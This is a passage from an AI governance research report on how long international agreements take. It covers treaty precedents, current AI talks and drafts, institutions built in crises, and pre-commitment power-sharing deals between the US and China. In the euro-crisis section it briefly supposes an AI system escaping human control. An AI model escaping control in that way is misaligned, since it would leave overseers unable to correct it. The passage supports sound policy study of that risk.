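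Negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty moved quickly once the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the same thing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, had failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

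A political deadline can also shorten ratification. The Paris Agreement on climate change took less than eleven months from adoption in December 2015 to entry into force on 4 November 2016, according to WIPO's treaty records. Governments hurried partly because the American election was due four days later and one candidate had promised to leave the agreement. The human part of the lead time can therefore shrink when politicians want it to, largely regardless of AI.

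The slow treaties were delayed for different reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed intrusive inspections of an ordinary civilian industry, and governments would not accept them until the Cold War ended. Negotiating the test ban's text took less than three years, but the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

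AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But no lab has a safer substitute to sell in place of its most advanced models. Adopting a treaty without the major powers, as happened with landmines, would also be much less useful for AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the labs it is meant to restrain.

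If talks on an AI treaty opened today and the treaty took as long as the Montreal Protocol, it would enter into force in January 2029, or in the spring of 2031 if it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even the earlier date would be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but it would be early enough under Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

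The treaties above all got at least as far as a text, but other negotiations produce no treaty. In 1995 the UN's disarmament conference agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but it has never produced a treaty. Talks on inspections for the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after more than six years. By 2021, half of the trade negotiations started by Canada and 42% of those started by the United States had failed, after at least 161 years of talks in total. A planner who takes two to five years as the normal lead time for an AI treaty is therefore also assuming that the negotiations will succeed.

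### Talks on AI so far

The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum that Canada bypassed over landmines, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. On 21 November 2026, 13 years later, they agreed to develop rules within two years.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on killer robots soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The countries agreed to hold talks but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The forum can act only if all 128 members agree. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the forum to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a handful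 of words until after four in the morning.

Some observers and former military officials now think states should be ready to start a separate process outside the UN forum. The landmine precedent suggests this could produce a text within a year or two, but probably without the big arms producers. A ban without them can still stigmatise a weapon, even among states that refuse to sign, but it cannot assure a government that its main rival has complied.

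Europe has come closer to a binding agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI and human rights on 17 May 2024. According to Irish Tech News, the negotiators included the European Union and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States, Japan and Israel. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from member states.

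Even this has been slow. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so none of the three required member states had ratified. Even if the convention had received the four remaining ratifications it needed in December 2026, its three-month wait would have delayed its entry into force until April 2027.

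The delay more likely comes from few governments treating the convention as urgent than from opposition to it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

The convention is also weakest on the companies that build advanced AI. It requires states to address risks from private actors but lets them choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to private companies, Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", and the European Union will rely mostly on its own AI Act. This flexibility made the text easier to accept, but it means ratification may change very little at AI companies.

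The UN avoided ratification by using a General Assembly resolution to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Less than a year later, the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva, where the panel was to present a preliminary report. A resolution can create a forum and pay for its staff, but it cannot make a lab or a government hand over information.

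In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN advisory body that preceded the two bodies, see them as a start toward an international AI agency. The agency would maintain shared evidence, support common standards and help governments build expertise. To avoid paralysis, they would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies instead of a universal treaty, and let the United States and China join later. Chesterman argued elsewhere that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, but he now argues that the world should not wait for one.

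Chesterman and Hall's proposal competes with others for the same governments' attention. They were responding to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called for a US-led forum and, they complain, left out the UN entirely. A coalition of middle powers could start sooner than a UN treaty or a forum that depends on Washington. It could do useful work on testing and training, but it could not restrain American and Chinese labs by itself.

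Britain has chosen the G20, which includes the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, as the forum for a global AI deal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented Britain in September as an "honest broker" with good relations on all sides. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Manchester Compact would rest on four principles: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

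A G20 declaration needs no ratification, so governments could agree on the compact during 2027, about a year after Burnham announced it. The compact would then be an agreed text, the second stage of readiness. But the G20 normally decides by consensus, and President Trump has called warnings about existential danger from AI a hoax, though Burnham says Trump accepts some of the risks. Keeping the principles vague is the most likely way to get everyone to agree.

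The technical work may be more useful. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the compact stated which figures a lab should report and who could check them, governments could copy the wording into their own laws without waiting for a treaty.

### Designs that lower the cost of acting early

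Treaty drafters have long dealt with technical facts they expected to change. One solution is a framework convention, which sets general aims and a way of making decisions but leaves specific duties to later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals because governments could not yet agree on any. When they did agree two years later, they already had a legal basis and an established group of negotiators.

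The Montreal Protocol then made its limits easy to change. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a qualified majority if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. Adding a chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify. The first version required members only to halve their use of the main chemicals, but in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

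An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. Members might adjust a reporting threshold or a list of tests by vote, while any new kind of restriction would need ratification. This would help with the problem the AI Futures Project had in 2026, when its favourite measure of progress became outdated within months. But legislatures would have to accept in advance changes they have not seen.

A framework treaty only helps if it can enter into force before the hard parts are settled. The Vienna Convention could do so, but the Pandemic Agreement has to wait for its annex, so disagreement over the one system the annex covers holds up the whole treaty. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments again promised to finish the annex by May 2027. If they do, and states then ratify as quickly as they ratified the High Seas Treaty,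 the agreement will enter into force around mid-2029, more than seven years after governments decided to negotiate it.

Time limits also make early commitment less risky. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that states uncertain about who will gain from an agreement can accept it for a limited period, then renegotiate once they have seen how it works. Her main case was the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Italy and other states giving up the option of nuclear weapons did not want to be bound permanently by terms whose effects they could not foresee. The treaty therefore provided for a review conference every five years and a decision after 25 years on whether to extend it. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

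A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it, whereas a review clause only obliges them to look at it again. A sunset clause gets rid of a bad agreement by default, but it can also end a good one if relations have soured by then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A review clause is therefore safer for an agreement meant to restrain a dangerous race.

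The intervals between reviews would also have to be much shorter. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, where a century of technology arrives in a decade, 25 years' worth of change would take two and a half years. Annual reviews would sometimes be too infrequent, so a trigger point like the one they propose for an intelligence explosion could prompt extra ones between the fixed dates.

Governments can also have a treaty text drafted before anyone is willing to sign it. This saves little time by itself, but it shows early where people disagree. Officials can object to specific clauses, work out what their country would need in return, and learn which promises they could not check.

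### Drafts on offer

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text and a commentary on precedents. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the training of new models and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, possibly for decades.

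The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ basic calculations in total, and would have to approve and monitor those that use more than 10²². The upper limit is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many calculations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check how owners use the chips.

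Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They want a text ready for when it does, and they also propose a version that builds up to the full agreement in stages. One reason they give for adopting it early is that verification could become much harder if AI chips spread more widely or developers need fewer of them. Their estimates also show the danger of leaving countries out. They think an American pause alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an American-Chinese agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

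The limits in the draft will become outdated. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms make a model trained with the same amount of computing more capable every year, so a limit that is safe now may be too loose by the time a treaty enters into force. They propose letting the parties change the limits, under an executive council that would at first consist of only the United States and China. Two governments can agree on a change faster than 128 can, but the other countries would be accepting restrictions on their own industries with little say over how those restrictions develop. Boudreaux and colleagues' account of the Baruch Plan suggests that these countries may balk if the terms appear to preserve another country's lead.

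The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a broader and less restrictive treaty in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). States would first agree on common aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI, managing global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future, and then add protocols on particular problems. More governments could accept this than a halt. But the convention alone would restrain nobody, so its value in an intelligence explosion depends on how soon the first protocol on dangerous AI follows.

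Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another. The first is regulation within each country, which would begin by requiring notice of large training runs and could end with regulators deciding whether a company may release a model. The second is an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would check that national regulators meet common standards. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries the agency had not certified from importing the most advanced chips. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together.

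Access to chips gives countries a reason to join, which the Council of Europe's convention largely lacks. But countries must set up regulators before the agency can certify them, and the agency must certify some before the chip agreement can exclude uncertified countries. Ord warned about this kind of serial dependence. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy.

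The early steps could still happen quickly, because national notification rules and trial audits need no treaty. Government AI institutes already cooperate through an international network, which Belfield counted as an early phase of the agency. Much of the plan rests on his assumption that the most advanced AI will keep needing huge, visible concentrations of chips. If better algorithms, or training split across many sites, removed that need, the chip agreement would lose most of its purpose, but regulators experienced in inspecting labs would still be useful.

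## Institutions built during crises

Treaty-making is slow in ordinary times, and Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He traces the League of Nations to the First World War, the United Nations to the Second, the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of 1914–18. If he is right, it may be impossible to build the most ambitious AI institutions before a crisis, and the useful work until then is preparation.

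Chesterman's claim that new institutions require a crisis is too strong. The World Trade Organization came out of trade talks that ran from 1986 to 1994, and no war or crash had set them off. Chesterman himself cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. His claim is also hard to refute, because he does not specify how soon after a crisis the institution has to appear. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and few twelve-year periods in the last century lacked a disaster. A crisis is also not enough by itself. Governments still struggle to act on climate change even though, as he notes, scientists broadly agree about it.

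A weaker but more plausible claim is that a crisis lets governments do in months what would otherwise take years. The table gives the main dates for eight attempts.

| Attempt | What existed before | Shock | Agreement | Able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The League of Nations | War in Europe, Sept 1939 | June 1945 | Oct 1945 |
| International Monetary Fund | No comparable fund | War in Europe, Sept 1939 | July 1944 | March 1947 |
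| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | The new United Nations | Hiroshima, Aug 1945 | None | Never |
| International Energy Agency | An oil-sharing scheme | Oil embargo, Oct 1973 | Nov 1974 | Nov 1974 |
| Financial Stability Board | A forum of regulators | Lehman Brothers fails, Sept 2008 | April 2009 | June 2009 |
| Temporary euro rescue fund | The EU budget and central bank | Greek deficit revealed, Oct 2009 | May 2010 | Feb 2011 (first loan) |
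| Permanent euro rescue fund | The temporary fund | The same | Feb 2012 (final treaty) | Oct 2012 |
| COVAX, for sharing vaccines | Three global health bodies | COVID-19 emergency, Jan 2020 | June 2020 | Feb 2021 (first doses) |

### Wartime drafting

Planning for the United Nations began before the United States entered the Second World War. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* dates the first American advisory committee to 27 December 1939. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough study based on 20 hours of work, reports that the effort then stalled until 1942, when a State Department subcommittee began work on an international organisation. The subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and Roosevelt had a preliminary draft by March 1943. By the end of that year, the draft contained a small council in which four great powers held vetoes, an assembly of all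 nations, a secretariat and a court.

The four powers negotiated over these ideas at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from August to October 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the council's voting rules at Yalta the following February. Delegates from around the world therefore had a draft to debate when they met in San Francisco in April 1945, and they signed the Charter two months later. Time's *From Where to Where* estimated that only a quarter of the Charter came from the Dumbarton Oaks draft, but called that quarter its backbone.

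The planners also worked to secure ratification. Woodrow Wilson had some 150 experts prepare for the peace talks after the First World War and plan the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the United States out of the League. Roosevelt and Truman gave senior Republicans major roles in the negotiations. The State Department ran its first big publicity campaign and sent the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43% in December 1944 to 60% by March. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 a month after the signing. The Charter entered into force in October, four months after it was signed, which is very quick for a treaty.

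Almost none of the people who wrote the UN Charter knew about the atomic bomb, which the United States first tested 20 days after they signed it. *A tragic illusion* (2020), an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, recounts that Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised Truman in April to postpone the San Francisco conference until governments could absorb what the bomb meant, but Truman went ahead. John Foster Dulles, who had helped draft the Charter, called it "obsolete before it actually came into force" in 1953, when he was Secretary of State. He was confident that delegates who knew about the bomb would have written much stronger provisions on disarmament.

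Countries signed the UN Charter in June 1945, in the last months of the wartime alliance, and its text did not address atomic weapons. A later conference might have addressed them, but it might also have failed to agree on anything, since the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over atomic weapons by the end of 1946. Truman promised at the signing that countries would improve the Charter as conditions changed, but they have hardly altered it since.

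The Bretton Woods conference of July 1944 followed about three years of preparation. The British economist John Maynard Keynes and the American Treasury official Harry Dexter White each drafted a plan in 1941, according to a Cato Institute preface to the conference transcripts. Officials then spent more than two years reconciling the two plans and published a joint statement in April 1944. At the three-week conference that July, delegates from 44 countries agreed on the charters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and of the World Bank.

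According to the IMF, the Fund began operating only in March 1947, and its designers had misjudged the conditions it would work in. Britain made sterling freely exchangeable for dollars that summer, at American insistence, and gave up after 37 days. Western Europe's currencies did not become convertible until the end of 1958. Knorr (1948), in *The Bretton Woods Institutions in Transition*, already thought that unforeseen circumstances might force drastic revision or failure. Kindleberger (1951), in *Bretton Woods Reappraised*, wrote that "by the unfair test of maximum hopes" the Fund and the Bank had clearly failed, and that such bodies must change in law or in practice to fit the real world. Both changed, and both still exist. Having early drafts sped up the work in 1944, and being free to reinterpret them later was at least as valuable.

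### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan failed despite the shock of Hiroshima, a detailed draft and a forum in which to negotiate it. In January 1946 the new UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. In March the American government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a detailed design for an international authority that would control uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators, and put the plan to the commission on 14 June, ten months after Hiroshima.

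Five days later the Soviet Union answered with a proposal to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side gave way. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The bomb alarmed both governments, but Americans worried about a future arms race while Soviet leaders already faced an American monopoly. Soviet scientists were working to end that monopoly, and did so in August 1949. Agreeing to the international authority proposed in 1946 would have meant stopping while they were behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, had a much more modest job than the proposed authority. It promoted civilian nuclear power and inspected what states agreed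 to let it inspect.

A crisis over AI could easily divide governments in the same way. If one country's lab pulled far ahead, its government might see AI as a danger that all countries should manage together, while rival governments saw a monopoly. In 1946, more drafting would not have resolved that disagreement over the bomb. An agreement made before either side knew who would get the bomb might have helped, but by August 1945 that was no longer possible.

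### Building on an existing body

People who built institutions in later crises usually had an existing one to start from, often left over from a smaller crisis. Western European governments had kept an arrangement for sharing oil since the Suez crisis of 1956. By 1973 it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and could operate only if every member agreed. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. The European governments didn't use the arrangement, partly because they feared provoking the producers, and the oil companies quietly spread the shortage across countries.

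In December the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, proposed that oil-consuming countries act together. Thirteen governments met in Washington in February 1974, and all but France agreed to set up a group of officials to work out a plan. The group finished its draft in September. In November, 13 months after the embargo began, the OECD created the International Energy Agency (IEA), and 16 countries signed the underlying agreement. They applied it provisionally from the start, and the agency used the OECD's building and some of its staff.

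The drafters had learned from the failure of the old scheme. Members had to hold emergency oil stocks, at first enough to replace 60 days of imports. If supplies fell by 7%, sharing would begin unless a large majority voted to stop it. A reluctant government, which could have prevented action alone under the old rule, now had to find allies. This automatic trigger is perhaps the best precedent for the trigger points that MacAskill and Moorhouse want for an intelligence explosion.

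Even so, the agency was founded too late for the crisis that prompted it, eight months after most of the producers had lifted the embargo in March 1974. It was also poorly suited to the next crisis. Members had prepared for a large loss of supply, but when the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, the overall shortage stayed below 7% and they never activated the sharing system. The harm came from panic buying, and the price of oil more than doubled.

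The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, was set up even faster. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, was founded in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and its members were mainly from rich countries. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. In November the G20 leaders called for the forum to admit more emerging economies, and it did so in March 2009. On 2 April the leaders renamed it the FSB and broadened its mandate. The board first met in June.

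This speed was possible because the board has no legal power over its members, so nobody had to ratify anything. It can set priorities, publish reviews and embarrass governments that fall behind. The forum had met regularly for nine years before 2008 without preventing the crash, and some of the bank rules that regulators agreed on afterwards were still not in force more than a decade later. A network of officials who already know each other can expand within months, but that does not mean they can make a bank or an AI lab do something it would prefer not to do.

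COVAX tried to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. It had a head start because three existing organizations ran it: Gavi, which had bought vaccines for poor countries since 2000; CEPI, which was founded in 2017 in response to the Ebola epidemic and funded vaccine research; and the World Health Organization. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the partners began raising money for COVAX on 4 June. The first doses reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating its own population.

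The partners had to improvise the money and the commitments. COVAX was still raising funds while rich countries were signing vaccine contracts. In May 2020, before COVAX launched, the United States and Britain together reserved up to 400 million doses of one vaccine. COVAX then relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in March 2021 India restricted exports to deal with its own outbreak. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. It eventually supplied nearly two billion, but most came after the worst of the emergency. Poorer countries remembered the wait when they negotiated the Pandemic Agreement.

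COVAX's failure is the most relevant of these for AI. Its founders had expertise, staff and a sensible plan within five months, but rich countries had not promised in advance to share vaccines. Once vaccines were in sight, every government had a strong reason not to make that promise.

### The euro rescue funds

The euro crisis comes closer than any other case to the speed that people fear for AI. In October 2009 the Bank of Greece announced that the government's accounts were much worse than previously reported, according to the *Timeline of events* (2018) from the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). On 2 May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF approved loans to Greece, which calmed investors for only a few days. *The €750 billion weekend*, part of the ESM's official history, describes what followed through the accounts of people who were there. The ESM is the permanent fund that grew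 out of that weekend, so its history is probably favorable.

On the evening of Friday 7 May, euro area leaders meeting in Brussels promised a "stabilisation mechanism" without saying what it was. Finance ministers had until Asian markets opened on Monday to design it. Benjamin Angel, a European Commission official, was called in by his director-general that night and drafted a proposal between two and six on Saturday morning. It would have let the Commission borrow against the EU budget, but that could raise only about €60 billion. To raise more, the Commission wanted guarantees from member states.

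Germany and some other countries refused on Sunday night. The Dutch official Maarten Verwey recalled that the Germans objected to guaranteeing the Commission, because that would shift power towards it, but not to guarantees as such. After midnight Verwey suggested a company that the euro countries would own themselves and that would expire after three years, and the Germans accepted.

Ministers still had to choose the size of the fund. Thomas Wieser, an Austrian official, called the result "a mixture of arithmetic and accident". He thought that €200 billion would be enough but asked for €400 billion, expecting to be bargained down by half. Nobody bargained, and officials added another €40 billion so that, with the Commission's €60 billion, the total came to a round €500 billion.

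The new company could not lend that Monday. It had no staff and, according to the ESM, Luxembourg later gave it €31,000 in start-up capital. For its first weeks it had a single director, and it made its first loan, to Ireland, nine months after the weekend. The ministers' announcement helped to calm markets, but it was the European Central Bank that intervened immediately. The bank had existed since 1998, already had the money and the staff, and could start buying government bonds at once.

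The permanent fund took much longer. EU law forbids members to take on each other's debts, and people had filed lawsuits in Germany against the rescues, so leaders agreed in December 2010 to amend the EU's basic treaty. Angel shut himself in his office for two days to draft the fund's own treaty, with the printed statutes of every international financial institution he could find. Ministers signed a version in July 2011, but the crisis in Greece and in the markets forced them to rewrite it. They signed the revised version in February 2012, and the fund opened that October, 29 months after the weekend in Brussels.

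Angel told the ESM that governments would never have agreed in 2010 to pay capital into a permanent fund, and that the temporary one helped to convince them. The drafters let the permanent fund's governors add new kinds of assistance without amending the treaty. Other changes remain difficult. The ESM's *History* records that members signed a treaty revision in January 2021, which every member's parliament must ratify. Italy's parliament rejected it in December 2023.

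Political scientists call this pattern "failing forward". Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) describe it as a cycle that starts when governments with different interests settle for the least that all of them can accept. The resulting institution is incomplete, and its gaps contribute to another crisis. Governments then strengthen the institution, again by as little as possible. The euro began this way, as a common currency with no common means of rescuing a member. Jones and his colleagues were puzzled that many leaders knew their stopgaps would not last and adopted them anyway.

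The pattern is common in Europe but not universal. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier expect it when a crisis is widespread, unfamiliar and threatening to the institution's survival, when European bodies already have some authority in the field, and when going back would do great damage. Greece, for example, accepted years of austerity because leaving the euro looked worse. Where these conditions are weaker, a crisis may produce little change. The EU has struggled, for instance, to respond to attacks on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier also warn that a union that always seems to be in crisis may lose public support.

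An AI crisis might well be widespread, unfamiliar and threatening, but the other two conditions are mostly missing. No international body has partial authority over AI labs that a crisis could enlarge, and a government that left a new AI forum would lose very little. Failing forward also depends on surviving each failure with enough time to learn from it. The euro countries had two and a half years between their first attempt and a fund that worked properly, but if an AI system escaped human control, there might be no chance for a second attempt.

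### Writing rules in turmoil

The political theorist Jon Elster found in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. His clearest exception is Sweden's 1974 constitution, which two parliamentary commissions worked on in undramatic circumstances for almost two decades.

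Elster thinks this timing is unfortunate. A constitution should last indefinitely, so its framers should write it calmly and look beyond their own interests. In turmoil, people are angry or afraid, and whoever controls soldiers or crowds can make threats. In 1789, radicals in the French assembly insisted on roll-call votes so they could circulate their opponents' names in Paris. Frightened delegates voted against their convictions, which helped defeat both a second chamber and an absolute veto for the king.

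But in calm times people may never agree, because they have no urgent need to. Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 tried to reform their constitutions without a pressing crisis, and both efforts stalled. Elster quotes the political scientist Peter Russell, who wrote that a country must feel "its back is to the wall" before its leaders will accommodate one another. These failures make Elster's evidence stronger than Chesterman's list, because they show what happened when people wanted change and had no crisis. Elster acknowledges that he covers only Europe and North America.

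In Elster's account, Americans wrote their constitution in 1787, when the economy was prosperous, because of a widespread belief that the country was badly governed and heading for trouble. Convincing evidence of a coming AI crisis might therefore prompt some of the institution-building that a real crisis would, which should encourage people who want to act early. The British government's reaction to its AI Security Institute's warning in November 2026 is a small example, though so far it has produced only a proposal.

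Elster also separates how a constitution is made from what it contains, and recommends procedures to limit the damage from turmoil. A specially elected assembly should write the text, because an ordinary legislature will tend to protect its own powers. The assembly should meet away from big cities and soldiers. Its committees should meet in private so that members can change their minds, and the full assembly should debate in public so that they have to justify their positions. Governments could agree on procedures like these for an emergency AI conference well before they agree on what it should decide.

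The parties would struggle to agree even on procedures, because procedures favour some parties over others. At Philadelphia in 1787 each state had one vote, and the convention set up a committee to settle how much weight small states should have in the Senate. James Wilson of Pennsylvania, a large state, objected that the committee would vote by the rule in dispute. His objection failed, and small states still have as many senators as large ones.

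In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht applies the worry about turmoil to AI. He expects the greatest danger to fall between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. He thinks that by then AI will have taken jobs and unsettled relations between countries, and politicians will be willing to consider drastic measures. Some of these will be prudent and others potentially disastrous, such as hasty nationalisation that concentrates power, crackdowns on the technology, and social programmes that governments cannot sustain. He also doubts that one more warning would help, since officials will be hearing alarms about everything at once.

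He advises improving the conditions for making decisions and leaving the decisions themselves until later. He wants people to work now on softening job losses, widening access to advanced AI and helping governments understand the technology. He opposes drafting detailed policies for superintelligence because nobody yet knows enough about it, and he thinks most such proposals so far have proved inapplicable.

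The UN Charter partly supports Leicht's argument. Its drafters worked for years and did not anticipate the atomic bomb. But that work also produced the council, the assembly and the secretariat, and the San Francisco conference would probably have failed without it. The parts of a draft that depend on guesses about technology go out of date first, while rules about who meets, who votes and how members amend the text tend to last, whether good or bad. Leicht's argument is therefore much stronger against a fixed limit on computing power than against a plan for an emergency council.

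Leicht also assumes that the interval will last years and sets aside a rapid intelligence explosion. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, governments may have no time to use their better judgement and would have to rely on whatever institutions they already had.

AI policy has already had some smaller shocks. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so when ChatGPT made generative AI famous late the next year, lawmakers could add it to an existing bill, though Chesterman describes their efforts as hurried. In mid-2026, worries about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to create a voluntary scheme, with classified benchmarks, for government scrutiny of the most advanced models before their release. The scheme may lead to something stronger, as the oil-sharing scheme of 1956 did. But Chesterman and Hall list several other forms that the first AI crisis could take, including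 a financial shock and a biological incident, and a scheme built around cyberattacks would not help much with either of those.

### The limits of these cases

In the successful cases, officials moved faster because they already had a draft, an earlier institution to copy or a standing network of colleagues. Even during his two days alone with the printer, Angel drew on decades of other people's work.

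These cases are not a random sample, however. They are famous mostly because governments did build something, and historians write far less about plans that were never adopted. Preparation may also be partly a result of likely success, since officials put more effort into planning where they already expect to agree. The United States and Britain could plan the IMF together in 1942 because they were allies. The Baruch Plan failed even though it was at least as well prepared as the euro fund.

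The cases provide even less evidence that institutions can start working quickly. Ministers agreed on the temporary euro fund in a weekend, but the fund took nine months to lend any money. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, the world would go through seven and a half years' worth of technological change in those nine months. Most of the other institutions in the table took even longer to start working, and several were built for the next crisis of the same kind. That approach is reasonable for oil shortages and bank failures, which recur, but it is a poor way to deal with a seizure of power or a loss of control over AI, which may happen only once.

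If Chesterman is broadly right, governments will not create a powerful international AI agency before something frightening happens, but they can still do much of the preparation that made a difference in these cases. Drafting an agreement and deciding whom to invite to an emergency meeting take few resources. COVAX's experience suggests also setting money aside in advance, and the IEA's suggests agreeing on a default that takes effect unless members vote to stop it. The hardest things to arrange beforehand are the authority and the means to act the same night, which the European Central Bank had in May 2010 and no international AI body has now.

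## Power-sharing agreements made before a winner is known

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain from them. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from agreeing to a policy against lightning damage, but only before lightning strikes the house.

Two people can insure each other in the same way. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other 25, and neither knows who will get which. A sack matters less to someone who already has plenty, so let the value of a harvest be the square root of its size. Without an agreement, each farmer gets a value of either 10 or 5, which averages 7.5. If they promise to split the grain equally, each is certain of 62.5 sacks, with a value of 7.9. Both prefer the promise, although it produces no extra grain. After the harvest, the luckier farmer would give up 37.5 sacks by splitting and get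 nothing in return.

In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggested that the United States and China could bind themselves in advance, so that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They would need to do this before either had won, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. Moorhouse develops the argument in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), reasoning that each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

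In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree on constitutional rules more easily than on ordinary laws, because they cannot tell how a lasting rule will affect them in future disputes. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls imagined a case of total uncertainty, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". As Iason Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the veil hides both their place in society and their own moral beliefs.

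Real governments are closer to Buchanan and Tullock's voters. They know their own values and wealth, and roughly who is ahead. Any agreement between them would reflect the power they have now, and countries that were not part of the negotiations might get nothing.

### When both sides would sign

Suppose two governments are racing to build superintelligence, and each values a share x of all future resources at √x. The winner takes everything, which is worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each values the race at 0.5 and a guaranteed half of the resources at about 0.71, so both should agree to an equal split. Once one of them has won, it will not sign, because signing would reduce what it has from 1 to 0.71.

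A government that puts its chance of winning at p needs a guaranteed share of at least p². A deal is possible if the two sides' minimum shares add up to less than 1.

| One side's estimate of its chances | The other side's estimate | Shares they need | Total | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.64 and 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
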